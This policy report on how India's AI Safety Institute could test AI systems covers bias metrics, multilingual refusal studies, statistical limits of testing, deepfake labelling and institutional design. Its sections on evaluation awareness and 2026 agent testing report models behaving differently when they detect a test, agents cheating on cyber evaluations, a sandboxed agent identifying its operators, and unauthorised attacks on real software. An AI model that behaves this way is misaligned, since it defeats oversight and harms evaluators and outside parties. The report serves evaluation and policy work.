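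For each sensitive attribute, such as sex or caste, a Bias Index measures how far the system's results are from a reference point. The overall Fairness Score is one minus the root mean square of these indices, so a system with no measured bias scores 1. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) proposed both measures for outside bodies to use in auditing and certifying systems. It left the repair of biased systems to others, and the IndiaAI Mission funds separate research on such repairs.

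A single score is convenient for a certificate but can hide the most important finding. A system with a Bias Index of 0 for sex, religion and region but 0.4 for caste would have a Fairness Score of 0.8, which looks respectable. The institute should always publish the result for each attribute next to the combined score.

The choice of reference model also needs care. Prakash and colleagues demonstrated their tool on COMPAS, a set of American criminal records, using as the reference a model trained under fairness constraints, which they describe as the closest to equal treatment. They reported that this model had a gap of 18.7 points between groups in how often it predicted the outcome, while a model they had trained to be racially biased had a gap of 10.6. The Bias Index measures distance from the reference in either direction, so the racially biased model would get an index of about 0.2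 for having smaller gaps. The institute could avoid this by measuring every system against a gap of zero. It should also test the tool on Indian records before relying on it, since American court data contain nothing about caste.

The standard suits the food software or a bank's credit model, but not a chatbot. It deals mainly with data in tables and models trained on labelled examples, according to *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025), which proposes extending it to images, text and generative AI. International documents could fill some of the gaps. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that would adopt an international report on bias word for word. A standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025) includes fairness measures and detailed test procedures. The institute would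 still have to decide which Indian groups to compare.

### How a bias test can fail

The most common obstacle will probably be missing data, because testers can't compare results across castes or religions if nobody recorded them. Some welfare schemes record whether an applicant belongs to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, because benefits can depend on it, but many other records leave this out. Collecting it for a test conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs. The white paper acknowledges this conflict with fairness, according to Independent Directors Databank.

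Guessing people's caste from their surnames to test for bias would create sensitive records without their consent and make the software look fairer than it is. If the groups are the same size and the guesses put one person in five in the wrong group, the 4-point gap in the worked example would appear to be 2.4 points.

A better method would be to ask a random sample of applicants for their caste and religion, with their consent and only for the test. The institute could keep the answers from the department that decides on benefits and delete them after the test. But people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so testers should report how many refused.

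Testers can also avoid using real people's data by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the surname or the village. If the software approves one and rejects the other, the name or the village made the difference. This method detects direct prejudice well, but it misses indirect harm. For instance, the software may reject everyone without a birth certificate, and families from one group may lack one more often. The paired applications would not reveal this because both would include a certificate.

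Good benchmark scores also may not predict what a system does in use. A model that refuses to answer whether a Dalit or a Brahmin is more likely to be a thief could still give Dalit applicants lower marks when an employer uses it to sort 500 CVs. A model with a poor score could sort the CVs fairly if the employer removes names and addresses first. Before using Indic-Bias scores to advise employers, the institute should also test five or six models on paired CVs and check whether the models with the worst scores make the most biased choices. If they don't, the benchmark is still useful for studying chatbots, but not for choosing hiring software.

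A developer may train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident. Nawale and colleagues released Indic-Bias as open source, so anyone can check their work, but the questions can also end up in the next model's training data. That model might then refuse the familiar pickpocket question but give a biased answer to a new one about shoplifting. The institute could write a few hundred new scenarios every year, keep them secret and compare each model's score on them with its score on the public set. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them, and its public score should not appear on a certificate.

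## Testing AI systems for security and safety

An AI system that treats every group alike may still leak its users' records or give them dangerous advice. The institute's mandate combines these two problems, since Sood's office wants it to test for "safety" and also to build cybersecurity tools, but they need separate tests. A security test checks whether an outsider can make the system leak data or disobey the organisation that runs it, while a safety test checks whether the system causes serious harm itself or helps somebody else to cause it.

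Suppose a state health department runs a telephone assistant that answers medical questions in several languages, looks up patients' records and books appointments. The assistant is insecure if a caller can get it to read out a neighbour's HIV result. It can also be unsafe without anyone attacking it, for example if it tells a man with chest pain to rest until Monday. Some failures involve both security and safety, as when a caller gets past the safeguards and obtains instructions for making a poison.

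The fixes usually differ too. The department can prevent many leaks by limiting the assistant to the records each call requires. Correcting the bad advice about chest pain may require retraining the model or involving a nurse.

### The steps of each test

For a security test of the assistant, the institute's staff would:

1. Decide what needs protecting and from whom. Here that means the records and the appointment book, and the possible attackers include callers, junior staff and anyone who can send the assistant a document.
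2. List everything the assistant can read, change or send.
3. Build a copy with invented patients, so that a successful attack exposes nobody.
4. Give skilled testers written permission, a fixed number of days and a clear goal, such as reaching a record they have no right to see.
5. Record every attempt, because "3 successes in 400 attempts" is more useful to the department than "vulnerable".
6. Tell the developer privately, wait for the repair, and then repeat the old attempts along with some new ones.

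For a safety test, they would:

1. Name the serious harms, such as a missed emergency, a wrong dose or help with a poisoning.
2. Write ordinary questions to which a wrong answer is dangerous, harmful requests that the assistant should refuse, and harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones. Without the last group, an assistant could pass by refusing nearly everything.
3. Have doctors agree on acceptable answers before anyone sees the assistant's.
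4. Put the questions to the version in use, in every language it offers, and more than once each, because the answer may change.
5. Have native speakers check a sample of the grades in each language.
6. For requests that could help a criminal, compare the answers with what the caller could already find through a search engine.

### Applications and frontier models

The telephone assistant is an application, with one job, a known set of users and limited permissions. Testers can leave its filters on, because they will also be on for callers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and thousands of applications may depend on it. Its testers want to know the most it could help a determined person do, so they may switch off the filters, give it software tools and let it work for hours. A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about the other,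 since a model that can't help with a cyber-attack may still give bad advice about chest pain.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, UK AISI's founding document, made the safety and security of the most advanced AI the institute's main focus. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems then available.

The white paper's phrase "deployed across sectors" most naturally covers applications such as the telephone assistant or a bank's credit model. It would also cover a general-purpose chatbot once Indians use it, but probably not a model still in a developer's laboratory. That gap is becoming more important. Britain's AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

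Starting with applications is still a reasonable choice for India. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and industry, which mostly builds applications. But the institute would also need to know whether a new model makes attacks on Indian banks or hospitals easier, and testing one application won't reveal that.

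India's AI Safety Institute could learn a good deal from models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An Indian laboratory could therefore study roughly what the most advanced closed models could do half a year ago. To test newer closed models, it would need the developers' consent, which even UK AISI can't count on. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that the two companies will not give UK AISI their new models to test.

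### Harmful requests in Indian languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model might refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Tamil. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on how often this happens.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra et al., 2026) tested four models with downloadable weights, including the Indian model Sarvam-M, on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers varied a short note at the start of each request. When the note announced a safety test, the models refused harmful requests about as often in the Indian languages as in English. The announcement raised refusals by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, so without it the refusal rate was presumably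 about 4 points lower in the Indian languages than in English.

The average gap is fairly small, and it doesn't hold for every model. Without any announcement, Gemma-3-27B already refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada. The Telugu figure is less certain, because a native speaker who checked the judge's labels disagreed with them much more often in Telugu than in the other languages. The harmful requests were machine translated from English, and native speakers checked only a small sample. People in Chennai may word such requests quite differently.

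*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covered more languages. Their team wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, which GPT-4o labelled safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

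This number overstates the disagreement, because a single odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each label independently had an 85% chance of matching the usual one, all 12 would match only 14% of the time. GPT-4o's own errors would account for some of the mismatches, since its agreement with human judges was only moderate (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The differences between languages are better evidence. Models more often gave safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more often refused or answered ambiguously in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, which would make it unsuitable for a Punjabi-language public helpline.

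The choice of model mattered even more than the language. The share of unsafe answers was about 1% for Grok-3, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21% for GPT-4o Mini and 50% for Qwen 1.5. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a department buying a helpline should compare several models in its callers' languages before paying for extra safety training in those languages.

The third study, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), carries MeitY's name. It describes a free test suite built on Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, and is another exception to Mayank Vatsa's complaint that India has no safety benchmark. One of the suite's six parts consists of harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. Another covers India's public digital systems, including the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network. It mixes requests for help committing fraud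 with legitimate questions, such as how to enrol for Aadhaar, so a model loses marks for refusing too much as well as too little. An Indian helpline needs a model that can tell the two apart, and foreign tests are unlikely to check for this.

All five models in the pilot refused every harmful request in the language test. However, each model received only five prompts in each part of the suite, so the language test could cover at most five languages, with one prompt in each.

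### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose testers put 300 independent harmful requests to the telephone assistant and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate may still be about 1%. A system that fails once in 100 requests has a 0.99 chance of handling any one of them correctly, and its chance of handling 300 in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one such system in 20 would pass the test without a failure. When a test finds no failures, testers can rule out failure rates above roughly 1% by the usual 95% standard, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this limit approximately.

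A low failure rate also adds up over repeated attempts. If the safeguards fail 2% of the time, the chance that they hold through 50 independent attempts is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

For each number of trials without a failure, the table gives the highest failure rate the test can't rule out and what that rate would mean for someone who tries 50 times.

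| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first row applies to each model's perfect score in *Inspect India Evals*. The paper acknowledges this weakness and recommends at least 50 samples per task, but 50 would still be too few to approve a public helpline. The full suite has more than 825 items across six parts.

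Both calculations assume the trials are independent, which is often untrue. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 300. An attacker also learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The table therefore suits a safety test with ordinary callers better than a security test, where the real risk is probably higher than the table shows.

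The institute can save money by testing some things less than others. UK AISI's free tool, optstop, stops a test where the estimate is already precise and continues it where the result is still uncertain. A small Indian laboratory could use it to spend most of its budget on the languages and harms with the least certain results.

### Models that recognise a test

More trials won't help if a model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In Garg and colleagues' study, the announcement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 points on average. A subtler comparison used two notes that both told the model its answers were logged. Refusals were 4.6 points higher with the note that also said an AI safety team would review the answers, although that note never used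 the word "test".

The announcement also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. A test that a model can recognise could therefore make an Indian-language helpline seem safer and less helpful than it is for callers.

Being told about a test is different from suspecting one, though, because a note about a safety review may work as an instruction to be careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. Garg and colleagues had switched off their models' reasoning modes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

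AI models commonly seem to recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used a simple classifier to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones based on the internal activity of six models. At its best, the classifier would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one developer's model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

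The institute could run the same requests with and without signs of a test and publish how the responses differ. It could also search the records of each test for remarks that show suspicion of being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to scan a random sample of its transcripts for such remarks, excluding cases where the instructions had already mentioned an artificial setting.

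Testing systems in use gives India an advantage because real calls already exist. If the telephone assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests in the test but only 80% of similar requests in last month's calls, the department should rely on the 80% figure. Testers would need the call logs, with callers' details removed, and enough harmful requests in them to make the comparison.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation shouldn't excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people affected by its actions were simulated. It also often took harmful actions even though, when asked directly, it said they would hurt real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspected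 a simulation. Their finding also gives testers reason not to rely on interviews with a model, though interviews take much less work than watching what it does.

### What foreign testers found in 2026

The British institute, UK AISI, tests AI agents' cyber skills in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without help. Several of the institute's findings from 2026 show how much skill this testing now takes.

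An AI agent's test results depend on how much computing power it may use. Raising the usual limit changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A laboratory that stops every run after an hour to save money may report that a model can't do something it would have done with a few more hours. The Indian institute should state the limit next to every result and run at least a few tests with a much higher one.

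In July, UK AISI reported cheating by AI agents in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer gets the same score as one that does the work, so testers have to read the record of what the agent did. One run may produce far more text than a person can read in a day. The institute has released free software, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help testers find the relevant passages, but testers still need the expertise to tell a clever solution from a cheat.

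An agent can also learn about its testers. In April, UK AISI described an experiment with an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate it from other systems. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This compromises confidentiality, and an agent that knows it is in a government testing laboratory also has good reason to suspect it is being tested.

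Newer models are not always safer, so a supplier's upgrade is a reason to repeat tests. In September, UK AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The institute needs all these skills to test agents that can run code, use the internet or act for long periods without supervision. It needs fewer of these skills to test a bank's credit model or most helplines, but Indian companies are starting to deploy agents.

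### Isolating the tests

In July 2026, a model under test at Britain's AISI acted against a real open-source software project, so anyone who tests AI agents has to isolate the test environment. The institute's *Incident Report* names open internet access as one cause, along with monitoring that was not designed to watch the test as it ran. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which made them seem impossible to complete by permitted means.

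UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). In a later post (AISI, 2026), it states the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

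An isolated environment can also fail because of an ordinary mistake. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, is a useful starting point for the Indian institute. It advises testers to limit what an agent may do, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to depend on instructions to the model or the model's built-in safeguards.

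Besides secrecy, these precautions are another reason for the institute to have its own small laboratory. If fifteen cells each run their own environment, the weakest one determines the risk to outsiders, and the hub may not learn of a mistake until somebody complains. Tests of agents with reduced safeguards belong in that laboratory, which needs a direct line to CERT-In and a named person who can stop a run at any hour.

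## Turning test results into reports, tools and standards

The institute's tests produce raw scores and transcripts that few officials could use. Its mandate includes four ways to make them useful: risk reports, compliance reviews, software tools and work on standards.

### Risk reports and compliance reviews

Suppose the institute has tested whether the state health department's telephone assistant recognises emergencies. A usable risk report needs at least the six parts below, and the results in this example are invented.

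| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Telephone assistant, version 3.2, filters on, tested 4–15 May |
| Access | Test account and 5,000 anonymised call logs, but no model weights |
| Method | 300 descriptions of emergencies in each language, graded by two doctors |
| Results | Missed 6 of 300 in Hindi (2%) and 21 of 300 in Santali (7%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 0.9–4.3% for Hindi and 4.6–10.5% for Santali |
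| Limits | No noisy phone lines, and no attempt to extract patients' records |

The last row matters as much as the results because, without it, a minister could cite the report as proof that the assistant is safe, even though nobody checked whether the assistant leaks records.

To turn a score into a risk estimate, the institute also has to know how many people depend on the system. If 2,000 Santali speakers call with an emergency each year, a 7% miss rate means about 140 missed emergencies, with an interval of roughly 90 to 210. Doctors would then have to estimate how many of those callers would get help some other way. The final number would be rough, but it could help an official decide whether to put a nurse on the Santali line.

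A compliance review checks each requirement of a rule separately and should state where the evidence is too thin to judge. The two documents can reach opposite conclusions. If no rule limits missed emergencies, the assistant can comply fully and still fail 140 callers. A video app that leaves the label off a clip of a politician dancing breaks the labelling rules but probably harms nobody. A combined grade would hide these differences, so the institute should keep the documents separate.

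Accounts differ on how far these reviews may go. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) expects the institute to "execute audits and certifications". But Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told Parliament on 19 December 2025 that the 2025 Guidelines introduce no statutory mechanisms such as independent audits or appeals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). His answer is better evidence of the government's intentions, although it came a month before the white paper. Without an appeals mechanism, a company would have no formal way to challenge a bad review.

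### Publishing the findings

If only the developer and the regulator see a report, developers will be more willing to hand over logs and models, and attackers won't learn of a flaw before the developer fixes it. But the callers won't learn of it either, nor will another state that is about to buy the same assistant. Publishing the report warns them and lets other researchers check the method. It also puts pressure on the developer to fix the flaw, which is valuable to an institute that can't order a repair.

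How soon the institute should publish a finding depends on whether it would help an attacker. A security flaw should stay private until the developer has fixed it or a deadline has passed, so that the developer can't delay forever. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days. The miss rate in Santali wouldn't help an attacker, and callers need to know about it, so the institute could publish it after giving the developer two weeks to correct factual errors. In either case, the institute should keep some test questions secret.

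The institute should also publish a list of the tests it starts. Otherwise a developer could make its approval of the report a condition of testing, and the public would see only the good results. With a list, anyone could notice when a test ended and no report followed.

### Three ways to authenticate content

The white paper calls for tools for bias, cybersecurity and content authentication. A bias tool would automatically count errors by group, and a cybersecurity tool might replay known attacks whenever a developer updates a system. Content authentication is harder because people who make harmful fakes try to defeat it.

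Suppose a newspaper receives a video in which the finance minister announces that all banks will close for a week. An editor can run three technical checks.

If a camera or editing program attached a signed record of a file's origin, the editor's software can check it. C2PA is the main open standard for such records. According to the law firm JSA (2025), the 2025 Guidelines recommend that industry explore watermarks and unique identifiers in line with C2PA.

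A valid signature is strong evidence of who signed the file but weak evidence of what happened in front of the camera, because someone could play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. More often, the file has no signature, and the editor can infer almost nothing from its absence. Many apps strip the signature data when people share a file, and Tattle (2025), a group that builds tools against online misinformation, described adoption of C2PA as slow.

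A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to the pixels or sound of a video as it generates it, and that matching software can find later. Unlike signed data, a watermark can survive a screenshot. But heavy compression, cropping or a pass through a second AI model may destroy it, and a forger who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermarking off. A forger could also add a watermark to genuine footage to make it look fake.

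**Detectors** are models trained on real and fake clips to tell them apart. They need no cooperation from whoever made the video, so they are often the only option left. They tend to do worse on poor recordings and on fakes from generators not covered in their training data. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, warned MeitY that AI detection "is not an exact science".

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose people upload a million clips to a platform in a day and 1% are undeclared fakes. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real clips would flag 9,500 fakes and 19,800 real clips, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

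The editor should run all three checks and then call the finance ministry. The institute could help by publishing error rates for the conditions Indian editors face, such as a Bhojpuri voice note forwarded and compressed several times.

### What the labelling rules depend on

India's 2026 rules on synthetic content rely on all of these techniques. They cover audio and video made or changed with AI or algorithms to seem real, but exempt routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). An earlier draft would have required a label covering at least 10% of the picture, but after objections MeitY required only a "prominent" label.

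A clip should pass through these stages:

1. The service that generates it adds a label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) explains.
2. Platforms that handle the clip may not let users remove the label or metadata, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.
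3. A platform with more than five million users asks the uploader whether the clip is synthetic.
4. The platform verifies the answer and makes sure that synthetic clips have labels, a duty set out in Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026).

The scheme should work well for people who are willing to have their content labelled. Someone who makes a fake with an open-weight model and lies to the platform avoids the first three stages, leaving only the platform's detector to catch it. WITNESS had asked MeitY to drop automated verification for this reason, but the final rules still include the duty to verify.

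A platform that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the protection in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act against liability for what users post. This gives platforms a strong reason to label or remove anything doubtful, including many of the 19,800 real clips in the example. Singh warns that short removal deadlines also push platforms to automate decisions, which could lead them to take down satire and political comment.

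Before checking any clips, a compliance reviewer would have to work out whether the rules cover the service and what is "technically feasible". The rules apply to "intermediaries", and *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports the government's position that whether a chatbot is one depends on what the service does. The institute could settle much of the feasibility question by publishing a yearly list of metadata and watermarking methods that work for each common file format. A company that used none of them would then have to explain why.

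### The 13 funded projects

The IndiaAI Mission pays universities, companies and non-profits to build many of the tools the institute would need. It chose eight projects in October 2024 (NDTV) and five more a year later from over 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, October 2025).

| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
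| Reducing bias in healthcare AI | NIT Raipur |
| Explainable AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Mindgraph |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| ParakhAI, for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| Track-LLM, for testing the governance of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
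| Saakshya, for detecting deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| AI Vishleshak, for detecting audio-visual and signature forgery | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
| Detecting fake voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |
| Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
| Anvil, for security testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

Machine unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. It could help a bank when someone withdraws consent for data already used to train its credit model. According to SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), IIT Delhi's project uses federated learning. This method lets several hospitals, for example, train a shared model without sending patient records to one another.

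There is little evidence of finished products. The clearest candidate is Nishpaksh, which automates the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's fairness standard and so probably comes from the centre's project with IIIT Delhi. According to a post on the company Watsoo's blog, *How IndiaAI’s New AI Solutions Will Make Tech More Trustworthy*, the Mission's chief operating officer at the time, Kavita Bhatia, expected four of the first eight tools to appear on AIKosh, the government's portal for AI datasets and models, by the end of 2025. The post does not report that they were released.

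Official descriptions from summer 2026 don't settle the matter. In July, Prasada told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that the government had approved 13 projects, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). The article describes all 13 as deepfake projects, but only three are. It calls Saakshya a framework "developed by" the two IITs but doesn't give an error rate, name a user or say where to get it. A week later, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reported that the government had "introduced" Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. Before using either tool, a police force would still need to know how often it is wrong. The institute could measure this by running all three deepfake projects' detectors on the same few thousand recordings.

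The selection also fits the white paper poorly. The second call for proposals invited work on watermarking and labelling, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead*, but none of the five winners is mainly about either. The Mission is paying for three detectors, while Sood's office favours records of origin. The Mission's choice is defensible because C2PA already exists and works in any language, whereas a voice detector trained mostly on American English may fail on Odia.

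### From a draft method to an Indian Standard

A test method is more useful when other laboratories can apply it and get the same answer. For example, the institute would draft instructions for the false-rejection test for the software that decides who gets subsidised food, and two laboratories would try them on the same records. If one found a gap of 4 points and the other a gap of 9, the instructions would be too vague.

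The Bureau of Indian Standards would then take over. One of its technical committees, with members from industry, government and universities, would revise the draft, put it out for public comment and deal with the replies. The bureau would then publish it as an Indian Standard. This takes time; the Telecommunication Engineering Centre needed nine months to get from the start of its consultation to a draft of its fairness standard. A published standard is normally voluntary until a law, regulator or government tender requires it.

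ISO and IEC develop international standards through a similar process, but national bodies vote on them, and the process typically takes about three years. The Bureau of Indian Standards can adopt the result unchanged, as it proposed to do with the international report on bias. This saves work and lets an Indian company use the same test for customers abroad. However, a text written for every country won't include a test comparing Dalit and Brahmin applicants, and an international technical report describes methods without setting a pass mark.

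The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well each system performs. A bank could be certified under it and still use a credit model that wrongly rejects more women than men. Officials who buy AI systems should therefore ask for test results as well as the certificate.

For most methods, India would do best to adopt the international procedure and add an annex with Indian groups, languages and sample sizes. The bureau could later propose the annex to ISO and IEC, since other countries with many languages have similar problems.

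### Building tools, drafting standards and judging compliance

The mandate would let the institute build a bias tool, help write the standard for measuring bias and then review whether companies meet that standard. Staff who have built a tool may draft a standard that favours it and excludes better tools. Reviewers may be slow to admit that their colleagues' standard is faulty. The institute would also have to judge systems that use its own tool, as with the hospital's bias checker.

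India already has a small version of this problem, because the Telecommunication Engineering Centre wrote the fairness standard and is also a partner in the project to build fairness tools. If Nishpaksh gives a racially biased model too good a score because of a poor reference model, the centre has to criticise its own project to point out the error.

Other industries restrict such combinations. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, prohibits them from designing the products they certify. The institute could follow the same principle in two ways.

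The cheaper option is to divide the staff into teams with separate managers and forbid anyone to review a system that uses a tool they built. This separation would be hard to maintain in an office of 20 people, because everyone would still report to the same director and depend on the same budget.

The stronger option is to give the jobs to different organisations. The institute's university and company partners would build the tools, the Bureau of Indian Standards would decide on standards, and accredited private laboratories would do routine compliance reviews. The institute would keep responsibility for its own tests and risk reports. Private laboratories also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they review usually pay them. The institute should therefore repeat a sample of their reviews.

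India should aim for this second arrangement, but it may not have enough qualified laboratories for several years. Until then the institute may have to do some reviews itself. It should at least publish which of its tools each reviewed system uses and ask an outside body to check those reviews.

### Foreign institutes and joint tests

A foreign institute could be that outside body, but India does not belong to the main international network of AI safety institutes. Governments set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI. The 2025 Guidelines nevertheless give India's institute the job of representing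 the country in the network.

The new name followed a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The change suits India, which has more to offer on measuring AI in its own languages than on the most advanced models.

Members of the network have already tested AI systems in an Indian language without India's participation. Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, with prompts about privacy, crime and other harms. The exercise relied on translation, but an Indian institute could have supplied native speakers to write the Telugu prompts from scratch.

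India may also have an alternative in the Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation. The programme of events for the February 2026 summit in Delhi, published by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, includes the network's launch. Its organisers include Digital Futures Lab, which works on one of the 13 projects, and the Centre for Responsible AI. These are research groups, so taking part would not give the Indian government a seat among the official institutes. But the network could produce a joint test sooner, because the Indian groups already have staff and test material.

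The institute could begin without joining either network. It could offer Singapore or Britain 500 carefully checked health questions in Santali and Bhojpuri, run them on the same model as its partner, and compare the scores. If the scores differed, each side would learn something about its testing method before a hospital relied on it.

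## Judging whether the institute can do the job

A working institute signs contracts, pays staff and publishes results, so outsiders can judge it without inside access. The table lists seven things to check, the evidence that would settle each one, and the public record as of December 2026.

| Check | Good evidence | Public record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A founding order or statute that names the legal body | Official descriptions conflict |
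| Director and staff | A named head with a fixed term, and a count of full-time testers | No record found |
| Budget | A separate line in the IndiaAI Mission's accounts | Separate figure unknown; the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar has 20.46 crore rupees over five years |
| Computing power | Reserved hours on particular servers | The Mission has a large supply; the institute's share is unknown |
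| Access agreements | A signed agreement with a developer, bank or regulator | Unknown |
| Published tests | A dated report with the system, version, method and scores | Unknown for the institute; a small pilot, *Inspect India Evals*, carries MeitY's name |
| Action on findings | A repair, an order or a written reply that cites a test | Unknown |

"No record found" means that searches found no record, which doesn't prove that none exists. Ministries don't put every appointment online, and an official on loan from MeitY could be running the institute without a press release. "Unknown" means only that public statements don't answer the question.

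### Legal basis

Some official descriptions present the institute as already operating. In a written reply quoted in The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, the government described India establishing the IndiaAI Safety Institute "to coordinate efforts on responsible AI". In its issue for the second half of March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as "working" to build safety and trust, with a hub-and-spoke model connecting universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies.

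The magazine is weaker evidence than its date suggests. It lists eight projects under way and more under evaluation, on subjects such as watermarking and deepfake detection. But IndiaAI had chosen five further projects in October 2025, so the page probably reused text that was at least five months old. Both descriptions are also about coordination, and would be accurate for a programme that funds research but has never tested a product.

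In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) referred to "ongoing efforts" to establish both the AI Governance Group and the institute. The group received a signed order two months later. Business Standard reported that in October the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, was still linking new projects to the institute's "formal constitution".

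The statements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the institute being a programme with no legal form of its own. MeitY could settle this by publishing the founding order, if there is one.

### Director and staff

The senior officials on public record belong to the Mission. Saurabh Vijay took over as its chief executive in June 2026, according to webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Shrivastava is also a joint secretary at MeitY. Both run a programme of more than 10,000 crore rupees, and other people held their posts in 2025. If a developer agrees on terms for a test with an official who then moves to another ministry, the developer may have to start again. A director with a fixed term of, say, four years would reduce this problem.

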